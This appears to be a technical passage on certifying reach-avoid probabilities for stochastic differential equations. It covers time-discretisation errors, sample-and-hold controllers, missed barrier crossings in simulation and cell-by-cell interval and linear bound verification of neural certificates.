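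The derivation doesn't extend to SDEs, because noise moves the state in proportion to √s over a short time s, so the average speed grows without limit as s shrinks. The Taylor expansion still bounds the average change of V over a step, but no value of M bounds how far every path strays.

This leaves a second kind of transfer proof, which keeps the stepped argument and adds a bound on excursions between steps. It needs

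- a decrease condition for the true SDE observed every h units of time, which follows from the one for the Euler model if a bound on the one-step error is smaller than the decrease;
- a bound q on the probability that a path strays further than some distance r during a step;
- an unsafe set enlarged by r, so that a path has to stray that far to reach the real one between steps.

The certificate limits the mean number of steps before the process stops to V(x₀)/ε, so the probability that any excursion occurs before then is at most q·V(x₀)/ε. Adding q for every possible step would give a useless bound, because the number of steps has no upper limit.

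In the small example with h = 0.01, the average change in x² under the SDE differs from the average change in the Euler model by at most about 0.0004 for |x| between 0.5 and 2. This is harmless because the average decrease in x² is 0.0025 at the edge of the target, where the difference is almost zero, and much larger further out.

If the SDE is known and the controller reacts continuously, the verifier can bound GV directly, so there is little reason to take either route. Time steps are unavoidable when the controller acts in steps.

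### Controllers that hold their input

A digital controller reads the state every h units of time and holds its input constant until the next reading. The state keeps moving continuously in between, under noise and an input that is increasingly out of date. The small example then obeys

dX = (X − 2x̂)dt + 0.5 dW,

where x̂ is the latest reading. This is neither the closed-loop SDE, whose input follows the state at every moment, nor the Euler model, which also holds the X in the drift constant.

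The mean state at the next reading is a multiple of x̂, and the three models give different multiples:

| Interval h | Input follows the state | Euler model | Input held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.718 |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | −0.5 | −2.48 |

At h = 1.5 the first two models are stable, but the real system oscillates with growing amplitude. Holding the input destabilises it once h exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. A correct stability proof for either of the first two models would therefore not apply to the real system.

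Holding the input has little effect when the intervals are short. Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026) bound this effect for randomised policies in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*. At each reading, the policy draws an action from a distribution that depends on the state, and the controller holds that action until the next reading while the state follows the SDE. They compare the total discounted reward with that of an idealised controller that averages over the policy's distribution at every moment. For a fixed policy, the two rewards differ by at most a constant times h·|ln h|, which is about 0.046 for h = 0.01 and 0.007 for h = 0.001.

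This rate is faster than one might expect, since the state moves by about √h between readings. Pham and colleagues obtain it by comparing probability densities instead of individual paths. Noise in every direction smooths the density, so the density changes by an amount of order 1/i during the i-th interval. Multiplying these changes by h and summing them over roughly the first 1/h intervals gives the factor h·|ln h|.

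The theorem does not provide a certificate for the small example. Its constant has no stated numerical value and grows with the peak density of the action distribution, which is infinite for a deterministic rule such as u = −2X. Pham and colleagues approach the best deterministic controller by making the policy less random as h shrinks, but the error bound then falls only roughly like h^(1/(N+1)) for N control inputs, or about √h for a single input. The result also concerns accumulated reward, whereas a reach-avoid probability depends on whether a path touches a set even for a moment.

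For the small example we can get an actual number. With the input held, the generator of x² is

−2x² + 0.25 + 4x(x − x̂).

It remains negative everywhere outside the target as long as the state is within 0.125 of the latest reading. A controller that took a new reading whenever the state had moved by 0.1 would satisfy the decrease condition at every moment, with ε = 0.05, so the original 91% guarantee would still hold.

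A controller that reads the state at fixed intervals cannot guarantee this. At h = 0.01, noise carries the state more than 0.125 from the latest reading in about 2% of intervals. The argument about excursions helps here, with the unsafe set enlarged from |x| ≥ 2 to |x| ≥ 1.75, where x² is at least 3.06. Between consecutive readings outside the target, x² falls by at least 0.0024 on average, which follows from the exact solution of the equation with x̂ held fixed. The probability that a reading falls in the enlarged unsafe set before one falls in the target is therefore at most 0.36/3.06, or 11.8%, and the mean number of intervals is at most 150.

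A path that was below 1.75 at the last reading has to move outwards by at least 0.25 to touch the real unsafe set before the next reading. That is about five standard deviations of the noise in one interval, and its probability is at most 1.3 in a million. The mean number of intervals is at most 150, so the total probability is at most about 0.02%. The digital controller therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 88%. The same certificate guarantees 91% when the input follows the state continuously, and almost all of the difference comes from enlarging the unsafe set.

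## What simulated trajectories show

The Euler–Maruyama scheme can provide time-stepped models for proofs, but it is more commonly used for simulation. An engineer picks a start state and runs the scheme with steps of length h until the state enters the target or the unsafe set, or the run reaches a time limit. The fraction of failures over many runs is an estimate of the probability of failure. To support a lower bound on the probability of success, the study must count runs that reach neither set by the time limit as failures.

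The estimate can be wrong because the number of runs is finite, because the program checks each path only at the grid times, and because the scheme solves the equation only approximately. More runs reduce only the first error.

### No failures in 1,000 runs

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence. In the small example, the true failure probability from x = 0.6 is about 6 in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 runs would almost certainly show no failures, but supporting a bound of one in a million would take three million runs without a failure. The certificate exp(1.9x²) proves a success probability of 99.9%, and supporting that figure by simulation would take about 3,000 runs without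 a failure.

The 0.3% also depends on how the engineer chose the start states. If they were drawn at random, it bounds the failure probability averaged over the distribution they were drawn from. The reach-avoid probability is instead the smallest success probability over all start states. Suppose a policy always fails from 0.1% of the start states and always succeeds from the rest. Its reach-avoid probability is zero, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs from random start states would all succeed.

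Even with well-chosen starting states, the bound applies to the simulated process, and it carries over to the SDE only if the other two errors are small.

### Crossings between time points

Suppose that a path with constant noise strength σ is at x at one grid time and at y at the next, both below a barrier b. The probability that it touched the barrier in between is

exp(−2(b − x)(b − y)/(σ²h)).

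This is the Brownian-bridge formula, which follows from a symmetry. If we reflect a driftless path in the barrier from the moment it first touches b, a path that ends at y becomes an equally likely path that ends at 2b − y. The probability of a touch is therefore the normal density of a move from x to 2b − y divided by that of a move from x to y, which simplifies to the formula. A constant drift does not change this probability once both endpoints are known.

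In the small example with h = 0.01, a path that was at 1.95 at two successive grid times entered the unsafe set between them with probability 13.5%, but the simulation records no failure.

For standard Brownian motion started at zero, the effect on the final count is easy to calculate. The probability of exceeding 2 within one unit of time is 4.55%. A program that looks only at grid times sees less:

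| Time between looks | Apparent probability | Share of crossings missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 4.55% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 4.49% | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 3.96% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 36% |

More runs do not remove the error. With a million runs at h = 0.01, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.92% to 4.00%, which excludes the true value.

The figures for the three grids come from a correction developed in finance. A barrier option is a contract whose payoff depends on whether a price reaches a set level. Pricing formulas usually assume that someone watches the price continuously, while many contracts check it only at fixed times. Broadie, Glasserman and Kou (1997), in *A Continuity Correction for Discrete Barrier Options*, showed that the continuous formula remains accurate if one moves the barrier outwards. For Brownian motion the shift is

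0.5826·σ√h.

At h = 0.01 the barrier moves from 2 to 2.058, and a continuously watched path has a 3.96% probability of exceeding 2.058. The constant 0.5826 is the average overshoot, in standard deviations of one step, when the program first records a path above a distant barrier. *Continuity correction for barrier options in jump-diffusion models* (2010) states the same relation for the running maximum of the path, with a remaining error that shrinks faster than √h.

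The bias is of order √h because a path typically moves by about σ√h between two checks. Most of the paths that the program misses rise above the barrier by no more than about that distance, and the share of such paths is proportional to √h. Halving the bias therefore takes four times as many steps.

In *Weak approximation of killed diffusion using Euler schemes*, Gobet (2000) established this rate for SDEs in several dimensions. A killed diffusion is an SDE whose path ends when it leaves a given set. Gobet compared two versions of the Euler scheme with N steps. One follows the noise throughout each step, and the other checks the path only at the grid times. The error is of order 1/N for the first and 1/√N for the second, so for small steps, missed crossings cause more error than solving the equation approximately. Gobet also found that the 1/√N rate is exact, so a sharper analysis can't improve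 it.

The 2000 result assumes noise in every direction. *Exact approximation rate of killed hypoelliptic diffusions using the discrete Euler scheme* (Gobet and Menozzi, 2004) proves the same rate for systems where noise acts directly on some coordinates and spreads to the others through the drift, as in the pendulum benchmark. The theorem requires the noise to push the state directly across the boundary, which it does when the boundary is a limit on the pendulum's angular velocity, but not when it is a limit on the angle.

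In a reach-avoid problem, the program can also miss entries into the target. The run then continues and has more time to fail, which raises the apparent failure probability. For the small example with h = 0.01 and a start at 0.6, shifting both boundaries by 0.029 gives a rough estimate of the two effects. Missed entries into the unsafe set lower the apparent failure probability by a little over a third, and missed entries into the target raise it by about a fifth. Together, they make it about 4.6 in 10 million instead of 5.9 in 10 million.

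### Errors of the integration scheme

Even at the grid times, the simulated state does not have exactly the true state's distribution. Two notions of convergence describe how this error shrinks with h. A scheme converges strongly if the average distance between the simulated and true states at a fixed time, both driven by the same noise, goes to zero as h does. It converges weakly if the average of f(simulated state) goes to the average of f(true state) for every smooth function f whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial.

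If the drift and the diffusion have global Lipschitz constants, the Euler–Maruyama scheme converges both strongly and weakly. Its strong error is generally of order √h, and its weak error is of order h given enough smoothness. A stochastic Runge–Kutta scheme can reduce these errors by evaluating the drift and the diffusion at additional points within each step. It still returns states only at the grid times, so it can also miss crossings between them.

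These statements concern the limit of small steps. At a fixed step size, the error depends on constants that are rarely known, and a simulation with a small error in an ordinary average can have a large error in the probability of a rare event. In the small example, the long-run variance of the simulated state is 0.25/(2 − h), while the true value is 0.125. At h = 0.01 the variance is only 0.5% too high, but the simulated state spends about 8% too much time near |x| = 2. At h = 1 the variance is twice the true value. Beyond h = 2 the simulation is unstable, although the real system is stable. Each step then multiplies the state by 1 − h, which is below −1, so the state alternates in sign with growing amplitude.

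For some systems, no fixed step size is small enough to rule out such swings. Consider

dX = −X³ dt + dW,

whose drift pulls the state back more strongly the further out it is. An Euler step takes y to y − hy³ plus noise. Once |y| exceeds √(2/h), the step overshoots zero so far that the state ends up further away than it began. With h = 0.01 and no noise, a state of 20 goes to −60, then to 2,100, then to about −93 million. The true solution without noise would fall from 20 to 6.7 in the first step.

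Noise rarely carries the state that far, but Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, proved that these rare paths dominate the average. As the number of steps grows, the probability of such paths shrinks no faster than exponentially, while their size grows double-exponentially. The simulated mean square of the state at a fixed time therefore goes to infinity as the steps get shorter, although the true mean square is finite. The same happens for any one-dimensional SDE if there is noise at the start, the true mean square is finite, and either the drift or the diffusion grows faster than linearly and faster than the other.

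Their experiment used the stochastic Ginzburg–Landau equation, a model from the theory of superconductivity that has a cubic drift and a known solution. Each estimate of the mean square at time 3 averaged 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps. With a noise coefficient of 7, all ten estimates overflowed and returned "not a number". With a coefficient of 6, five of the ten overflowed, and the other five lay between 0.51 and 0.55. The correct value was 1.54, but an engineer who got one of those five estimates would have seen a plausible number and no warning that it was wrong.

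Simulations of such systems often work in practice, and *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (Hutzenthaler and Jentzen, 2009) explains why. With N² runs of N steps each, the sample contains no exploding path once N is large enough, and the estimate converges to the true value with probability one as N grows. The paper proves this in one dimension for a globally Lipschitz diffusion and a drift that grows at most polynomially and satisfies a one-sided Lipschitz condition, which still allows a strong inward pull. For the cubic example started at zero, 512 steps and 262,144 runs gave a mean square of 0.4537 at time 1, compared with a reference value of 0.4529 from a finer simulation.

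The divergence matters less for a count of failures than for an average of V, because each failure adds 1 to the count however far the path goes, while a diverging path can add an enormous value of V to the average. Hutzenthaler and colleagues also note that individual simulated paths still converge to the true ones over a finite time. Checking the decrease condition by averaging V over simulated paths would still be exposed to the divergence unless the runs stopped at the edge of the region. A long time limit adds another risk, because for the cubic equation and any fixed step size, a simulated path that never stops has a positive probability of growing without limit.

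### A simulated 1.0 beside a proved 0.95

None of these errors affects a certificate whose verifier works with the formula for GV. Neustroev and colleagues integrate their SDEs with a stochastic Runge–Kutta scheme only to draw the sample paths in their figures. Their training and verification algorithm doesn't use the scheme, so an integration error could make a figure misleading but not invalidate the certificate.

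Kong and colleagues report both a proved bound and a simulated frequency for the four systems whose controllers they trained together with certificates. The proved 0.95 is a lower bound on the probability that the SDE itself reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set. It holds from every start state and covers every moment of the path. The simulated 1.0 is the fraction of runs that reached the target without being observed in the unsafe set first. The two are compatible, since a true probability of 0.97 or 0.9999 would satisfy the bound and could easily produce a perfect record.

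The paper doesn't report the number of runs, the step size or the integration scheme, and how much the 1.0 adds depends on all three. Fifty-nine runs without a failure are enough to support a success probability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Fewer runs would support less than the certificate proves. Many more runs without a failure would suggest that the certificate is conservative, but only for the simulated process and on average over the chosen starting states.

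The missed crossings are probably harmless in at least one of the four cases, the Lorenz system, which is a chaotic model in three dimensions. Its noise has strength 0.1, so at a step size of 0.01 the barrier shift would be only 0.006, while the safe set extends 5.5 from the centre in each direction. The system's drift contains products of coordinates and so grows faster than linearly, but runs that stop on leaving the region cannot distort the count by exploding.

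### Repairing the simulation

Accurate simulation takes much more computation when the bias is of order √h. With a bias of order 1/N, as for smooth averages, a study that balances bias and sampling error uses about N² runs of N steps, and ten times the accuracy takes about 1,000 times the computation. With a bias of order 1/√N, about N runs are enough for that balance, but ten times the accuracy takes about 10,000 times the computation.

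A bridge correction removes most of this bias. After each step that ends outside the unsafe set, the program uses the Brownian-bridge formula to compute the probability that the path entered the set during the step, and records a failure with that probability. For Brownian motion and a single barrier, this gives the correct 4.55% on average at any step size. In several dimensions, the program can replace the curved boundary near the state with a flat one and use the noise strength perpendicular to it. *Euler schemes and half–space approximation for the simulation of diffusion* (2001) develops schemes based on this approximation and shows that their error is of order 1/N under some conditions.

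It is simpler still to move the boundary. Gobet and Menozzi (2007), in *Stopped diffusion processes*, extended the shift of Broadie and colleagues to general SDEs in several dimensions, including regions that change over time. The program stops the path when it comes within

0.5826·|nᵀg|·√h

of the boundary, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and |nᵀg| is the strength of the noise in that direction. For the small example with h = 0.01, this means counting a failure at |x| ≥ 1.971 and a success at |x| ≤ 0.529. The remaining bias shrinks faster than √h. In one dimension, Cetin and Hok (2024), in *Speeding up the Euler scheme for killed diffusions*, use a scheme that evaluates the drift at the end of the step instead of the beginning, which restores the 1/N rate.

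These corrections make the estimate more accurate but do not bound its error at a given step size. A simulation with a guaranteed bound on its path error would provide such a bound. Suppose the simulated path stays within a known distance δ of a true path at every moment. If a run then stays more than δ away from the unsafe set until it is more than δ inside the target, the true path also succeeds. The program can count every other run as a failure. If all of a thousand runs were clear successes, they would show with 95% confidence that the SDE itself succeeds with probability at least 99.7%, averaged over the starts.

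Gobet and Menozzi cite work by Milstein and Tretyakov that obtains such path bounds for bounded regions. It builds on random walks on spheres, whose steps are set by distance instead of time. The program jumps from the centre of a small sphere to a random point where the path leaves it, so the path stays within the sphere's radius between jumps. Gobet and Menozzi consider their own shift computationally more direct. Neither of the papers presenting the two continuous-time certificate frameworks reports using a method of this kind.

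### Certificates learned from sampled trajectories

Trajectories can also serve as training data for a certificate. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, do this for deterministic systems in continuous time, where the only randomness is in the start state. They train a neural network B that should satisfy, over a time horizon T,

- B ≤ 0 on the start set;
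- B > 0 on the unsafe set;
- dB/dt < (1/T)·(smallest B on the unsafe set − largest B on the start set) along the trajectory.

B may rise along a trajectory, but too slowly to reach its unsafe level before time T.

The data contain each trajectory only at finitely many times, so Rickard and colleagues check the average slope of B between neighbouring samples and require a margin

d = t̄·M_f·(M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B).

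Here t̄ is the longest gap between samples, M_f is the highest speed of the state, and M_B is the largest gradient of B. L_f and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and of the gradient of B. Like the margin that Zhou and colleagues use for Euler steps without noise, d bounds how much dB/dt can change between two samples.

The resulting guarantee is statistical. With a stated confidence over the draw of the training trajectories, a new trajectory violates the conditions with probability at most ε. As in the scenario guarantee for sampled states, ε depends on how many of the samples would have been enough to produce the same certificate. The conditions on the start and unsafe sets have weaker support, because the algorithm checks them only on a dense grid of states.

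For a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, the new method used 1,000 trajectories to obtain ε = 1.5% with 99% confidence. An earlier method needed 257,149 pairs of states and 14 times the computing time, but it guaranteed safety from every starting state at the same confidence. In a four-dimensional example, the earlier method would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples. The new method used 100 trajectories, but its ε was 21%.

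Counting unsafe trajectories would give a tighter safety bound from the same data, without a certificate. If all 1,000 jet-engine trajectories stay safe, the probability that a new one is unsafe is at most 0.46%, with 99% confidence. The certificate's bound is looser because training fits B to the same trajectories that test it. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate for other reasons, in particular as a step towards designing controllers.

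Adding noise to the trajectories does not extend the method to SDEs. The margin d relies on a maximum speed, which a noisy path doesn't have, and even a valid certificate rises along much of a noisy path. In the small example, a simulated step of length 0.01 from x = 1 lowers x² by about 0.017 on average, but the typical fluctuation is about 0.1, so x² rises in 42% of such steps. The decrease condition limits the certificate's average change over all paths from a state, which a single sampled path does not reveal.

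## Proving the inequalities cell by cell

With the formula for GV, a verifier can compute the certificate's average rate of change at any state without simulating a path. It can also bound V and GV over a whole cell, so checking finitely many cells covers every state in the region.

### A cell that fails and two halves that pass

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of numbers. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends together and their upper ends together. It multiplies two ranges by multiplying each end of one by each end of the other and keeping the smallest and largest of the four products.

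In the small example, GV = 2x·(x + u) + 0.25. Substituting u = −2x simplifies this to −2x² + 0.25, but a neural controller allows no such cancellation. A simple verifier therefore bounds the control first and then puts its range into the drift. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.9, this gives

- control u between −1.8 and −1.0;
- drift x + u between −1.3 and −0.1;
- slope V′ = 2x between 1.0 and 1.8;
- GV between −2.09 and +0.15.

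The upper bound is positive, so the cell fails the check, although the true maximum of GV on it is −0.25. Interval arithmetic treats the ranges as independent even when they come from the same x. GV could reach +0.15 only if x were 0.9 in the drift and 0.5 in the control and the slope at the same time, which is impossible.

A cell may therefore fail because it contains a state that violates the inequality or only because the bound is too loose, so a failed cell is not by itself a counterexample. Splitting the cell tightens the bound. The upper bound is −0.05 on the half from 0.5 to 0.7 and −0.45 on the half from 0.7 to 0.9, so both halves pass, which proves the inequality on the original cell.

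For a cell that starts at a and has a width w smaller than a, the same calculation gives the upper bound

−2a² + 0.25 + 2aw.

The first two terms are the true maximum, so the overestimate is 2aw, and halving the width halves it. At the edge of the target, any width below 0.25 is enough. Further out, GV is more negative, so the cells can be wider. Three cells, from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 1.2 and 1.2 to 2, prove the decrease condition on one side, with upper bounds of −0.05, −0.03 and −0.71. The evenly spaced grid needed 18 sampled states there, plus a Lipschitz constant. The cells don't need a separate constant because each cell's bound already accounts for how much GV varies within it.

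Cells have to be small where the true margin is small. If the target were |x| ≤ 0.36, GV at its edge would be only −0.009, and the first cell would have to be narrower than 0.013. If the target were smaller than |x| ≤ 0.354, GV would be positive just outside it, and splitting would never make those cells pass. A program that computes only upper bounds cannot distinguish this case from a certificate that needs a few more splits, so it must stop at some depth. Evaluating GV at one state in each failed cell can help, because a single positive value refutes the certificate.

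### Bounds for a small network

The same rules apply to a neural network. Take

V(x) = 2 + tanh(x − 2) − tanh(x + 2),

a network with two hidden neurons. For the small example this is a valid certificate. V is at most 0.126 on the start set and at least 1.0007 on the unsafe set, so it guarantees a reach-avoid probability of 87%.

Interval bound propagation passes a cell through the network one layer at a time. In a linear layer, the upper bound of a neuron's input uses the upper end of each incoming range with a positive weight and the lower end of each one with a negative weight. Tanh is increasing, so applying it to both ends of the input range gives the output range. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.7, the first neuron's input lies between −1.5 and −1.3, and the second's lies between 2.5 and 2.7. The first output, t₁, therefore lies between −0.905 and −0.862, and the second, t₂, lies between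 0.987 and 0.991, so V lies between 0.104 and 0.152.

GV also needs V′ and V″. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², and its second derivative is −2·tanh·(1 − tanh²). Therefore

V′ = (1 − t₁²) − (1 − t₂²),

V″ = −2t₁(1 − t₁²) + 2t₂(1 − t₂²).

These formulas contain only the neuron outputs, sums and products, so they amount to another network with the same weights as V. The program can propagate the cell through that network too.

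| Quantity on the cell from 0.5 to 0.7 | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.104 to 0.152 | 0.108 to 0.147 |
| V′ | 0.154 to 0.240 | 0.154 to 0.240 |
| V″ | 0.347 to 0.519 | 0.380 to 0.479 |
| Drift x + u | −0.9 to −0.3 | −0.7 to −0.5 |
| GV | −0.172 to +0.019 | −0.108 to −0.030 |

The range for V is about 1.2 times as wide as the true one, while the range for GV is about 2.4 times as wide. Neustroev and colleagues saw the same pattern in their benchmarks, where cells often passed the checks on V but failed the check on GV. Splitting the cell at 0.6 works here too, giving an upper bound on GV of −0.006 from 0.5 to 0.6 and −0.035 from 0.6 to 0.7. With three more cells, divided at 0.9 and 1.3, the decrease condition holds up to x = 2, and it holds for the corresponding negative x because V is symmetric.

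With more layers, the formulas get longer. Kong and colleagues use certificates with two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and σ″ = (1 − 2σ)σ′. Let zₖ be the input to neuron k in the first hidden layer and yⱼ the input to neuron j in the second. Let Aₖᵢ be the weight from coordinate xᵢ to neuron k, Bⱼₖ the weight from neuron k to neuron j, and cⱼ the output weight of neuron j. The rate at which yⱼ changes with xᵢ is

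Sⱼᵢ = Σₖ Bⱼₖ σ′(zₖ) Aₖᵢ,

and the derivatives of V are

∂V/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ σ′(yⱼ) Sⱼᵢ,

∂²V/∂xᵢ² = Σⱼ cⱼ σ″(yⱼ) Sⱼᵢ² + Σⱼ cⱼ σ′(yⱼ) Σₖ Bⱼₖ σ″(zₖ) Aₖᵢ².

In the second derivative, the sum with Sⱼᵢ² comes from the curvature of the second hidden layer. The other sum comes from the curvature of the first hidden layer, passed on through the second. Every product in these formulas can loosen the bound, including the square. If Sⱼᵢ lies between −1 and 2, multiplying that range by itself gives −2 to 4, while treating Sⱼᵢ² as a square gives 0 to 4.

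For a mixed derivative ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xₗ, SⱼᵢSⱼₗ replaces Sⱼᵢ² and AₖᵢAₖₗ replaces Aₖᵢ². Kong and colleagues write out only the unmixed case, although their equations for the Lorenz system and for an aircraft show a single column of noise coefficients. If one Wiener process drives all three coordinates in these systems, the check must also include the mixed terms. Neustroev and colleagues use a recursion by Singla and Feizi that gives all second derivatives for any number of layers.

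### Linear bounds

A range bounds a quantity but doesn't show how it depends on x. Linear bound propagation instead bounds the quantity above and below by linear functions of x that hold throughout the cell. In the small example, the control u = −2x is already linear, so the drift x + u simplifies to −x and the method finds its exact range. A tanh neuron is not linear, but the program can enclose its curve between two straight lines, such as a chord above and a tangent below where the curve bends upwards.

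Products need a further step, because the product of two linear functions is not linear. Suppose that p lies between p₁ and p₂ and that q lies between q₁ and q₂. Then (p₂ − p)(q − q₁) and (p − p₁)(q₂ − q) are both at least zero. Multiplying them out gives two upper bounds that are linear in p and q:

pq ≤ p₂q + q₁p − p₂q₁,

pq ≤ p₁q + q₂p − p₁q₂.

These are the McCormick bounds, and any weighted average of them is also valid. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.9, with p = 2x and q = −x, the equal-weight average is −2.8x + 1.06. GV is then at most −0.09, so the cell that failed with plain intervals passes without a split. The overestimate is w² = 0.16, compared with 2aw = 0.4 for plain intervals. Halving the cell divides the overestimate by four instead of two.

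In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend this technique to the gradient of a network. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer. They start with the last layer's matrix and multiply in the earlier layers' matrices one at a time, applying the McCormick bounds with equal weights at each step. Optimizing the weights for each cell would tighten the resulting bounds but take more computation.

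### A verifier that runs between training rounds

Neustroev and colleagues train on sampled states and run a cell-by-cell check every 1,000 steps. They compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a software library for bounding neural networks. The check proceeds as follows:

1. Bound V on every cell of a regular grid.
2. Take the largest upper bound over the cells that touch the start set as α, and the smallest lower bound over the cells that touch the unsafe set as β. Return to training if 1 − α/β is below the required probability.
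3. Bound GV from above on the cells selected for the decrease condition.
4. Split each cell that fails in half along every dimension and bound GV again, until no cell fails or the splitting reaches its maximum depth.

The order saves work, because bounds on V are cheaper than bounds on GV and already rule out many candidates.

The certified probability also depends on the grid. If a single cell covers the whole start set of the small example, the upper bound on the two-neuron network above is 0.229 instead of 0.126, and the guarantee drops from 87% to 77%. With cells of width 0.1, the bound is 0.128. To leave room for such overestimates, Neustroev and colleagues train for a ratio β/α four times as large as the specification requires. For a 90% guarantee, they train for a ratio of 40, while verification requires only 10.

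Their penalty on the network's weights also makes the bounds tighter. If every input to a layer can vary by at most r, each output before the activation can vary by at most r times the largest sum of absolute weights into one neuron. Neither tanh nor softplus increases this variation. The product of these largest sums over all layers therefore limits how wide the range for V can become, and they add this product to the loss as the penalty.

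For the inverted pendulum, the grid had 400 intervals per dimension, or 160,000 cells, and failed cells could be split up to five times. Five splits make a cell 32 times narrower in each direction. Splitting only the failed cells avoids using a uniform grid of that fineness, which would have 164 million cells. For the two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, the grid had 200 intervals per dimension, or 40,000 cells, and failed cells could be split up to twice. On a laptop, one verification took an average of 14.9 seconds for the pendulum and 21.1 seconds for the geometric Brownian motion.

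### Training on the bounds themselves

Minimizing the sampled loss doesn't help with a cell that fails only because its bound is too loose. On the cell from 0.5 to 0.7, the two-neuron network satisfies the decrease condition at every state, so its sampled loss is zero, yet the upper bound on GV is +0.019. Because that bound is a formula in the network's weights, gradient descent can lower it directly, which is the approach Kong and colleagues take.

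Their loss adds a nonnegativity term to the sampled loss and uses the bounds on each cell in place of values at sampled states. One of their theorems states that the certificate is valid if this loss is zero.

Conversely, another theorem shows that if a network satisfies all the inequalities strictly, its loss is zero on every sufficiently fine grid. Because the relevant sets are closed and bounded, the network satisfies the inequalities with a common positive margin. As the cells shrink, sound bounds that become exact in the limit eventually differ from the true values by less than this margin. But the theorem doesn't give the required cell size or guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network. It also assumes that the size of the largest cell shrinks to zero, whereas the algorithm divides only selected cells and merges others.

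To keep the number of cells manageable, the program ranks the failing cells by the size of their violation at regular intervals and splits only the worst ones. It keeps a separate list of cells for each of the four conditions, so a cell that fails the check on GV does not force a finer grid for the check on V. It also merges neighbouring cells that pass by some margin, which Kong and colleagues tune by hand. The margin is needed because merging two passing cells can produce a failing one. In the small example with V = x², the two halves with bounds of −0.05 and −0.45 both pass, but merging them would restore the failing cell with a bound of +0.15. If the margin is too small, merging can undo much of the training progress, but it cannot make the final result unsound, because the loss must be zero on the cells that exist at the end.

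They usually start from a network trained on samples, and they can raise the required probability in steps. They can also train a neural controller with the same loss, and the controller affects only the bounds on GV. A smaller second hidden layer speeds up training. Scaling the inputs tightens the bounds and can also speed up training, but it can flatten the activations until their gradients vanish.

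### What each added dimension costs

Kong and colleagues compared their method with that of Neustroev and colleagues on fixed controllers, each with a required probability of 95%. They removed the older code's conditions for staying in the target so that both methods solved the same problem. The figures are averages over five runs.

| System | Cells, check after training | Seconds | Cells, training on bounds | Seconds |
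|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2D | 49,306 | 128.8 | 9,227 | 422.9 |
| GBM, 2D | 92,911 | 53.5 | 607 | 13.9 |
| GBM, 3D | 434,186 at most | Out of memory | 7,319 | 640.3 |
| GBM, 4D | Not run | | 61,228 | 4,241.4 |
| GBM, 5D | Not run | | 342,208 | 114,282.0 |

Training on bounds needed fewer cells than the older method in both two-dimensional cases. For the pendulum it used less than a fifth as many but took more than three times as long. It computes the bounds at every training step, and the older method only occasionally, so the number of cells is a poor guide to running time. In three dimensions the older method ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes. It had reached 434,186 cells, not many more than the newer method handled in five dimensions, so part of the difference may come from how the two programs store their cells.

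Computation grows steeply with dimension for both methods, as it does for grids of sampled states. Splitting a cell in half along every dimension produces 4 new cells in two dimensions, 32 in five and 1,024 in ten. Splitting only selected cells helps a great deal. The five-dimensional case used 342,208 cells, about as many as a uniform grid with only 13 intervals per dimension. Even so, going from four dimensions to five multiplied the running time by 27, with networks of the same size. Another 27-fold increase would turn the nearly 32 hours into more than a month.

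The time is spent covering the region with cells for a network trained by gradient descent. The five-dimensional system itself is not hard to certify. The hand-made function used earlier for the ten-dimensional version, a power of the sum of squares, satisfies the decrease condition in five dimensions by the same short calculation.

The number of cells and the time needed can also differ widely between systems of equal dimension. When Kong and colleagues trained controllers and certificates together, the three-dimensional Lorenz system needed 68,502 cells and about four hours. A model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, whose state is its airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt, needed 167,411 cells and almost 23 hours. The three-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, with its given linear controller, needed 7,319 cells and 11 minutes. The aircraft's aerodynamic forces depend on several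 states and inputs at once, so interval arithmetic can overestimate in more places.

### Solvers and methods for systems without noise

Without noise, GV has no second derivatives and is just the gradient of V multiplied by the drift. This easier problem can be proved in more ways, including with general-purpose solvers such as dReal. The user describes a violation as a formula, and dReal either proves that no state satisfies it or returns a candidate that satisfies it up to a small tolerance. Because of the tolerance, the candidate may not be a true violation. Kong and colleagues point out that such spurious counterexamples can cause extra rounds of training.

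Vertovec and colleagues compared dReal with their linear bounds on the same tanh networks. They use simplices instead of boxes. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions and has n + 1 corners in n dimensions. A linear function on a simplex takes its extreme values at the corners, so checking the bounds there is enough. If a simplex fails, the program splits it in two along its longest edge, whatever the dimension. Before each split, it also uses the opposite bounds to look for a state that certainly violates a condition, so it can disprove a certificate as well as prove one.

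For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the linear bounds took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On a third network of this size and on one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, dReal reached its time limit, while the linear bounds took 25 and 145 seconds. Part of the speed advantage may come from hardware, since the new method processes many simplices at once on a graphics card. The hardest case in the study was another network with two layers of 64 neurons, which took 36 minutes and about 3 million simplices. The larger network needed only 9,142, so network size did not determine the number of simplices.

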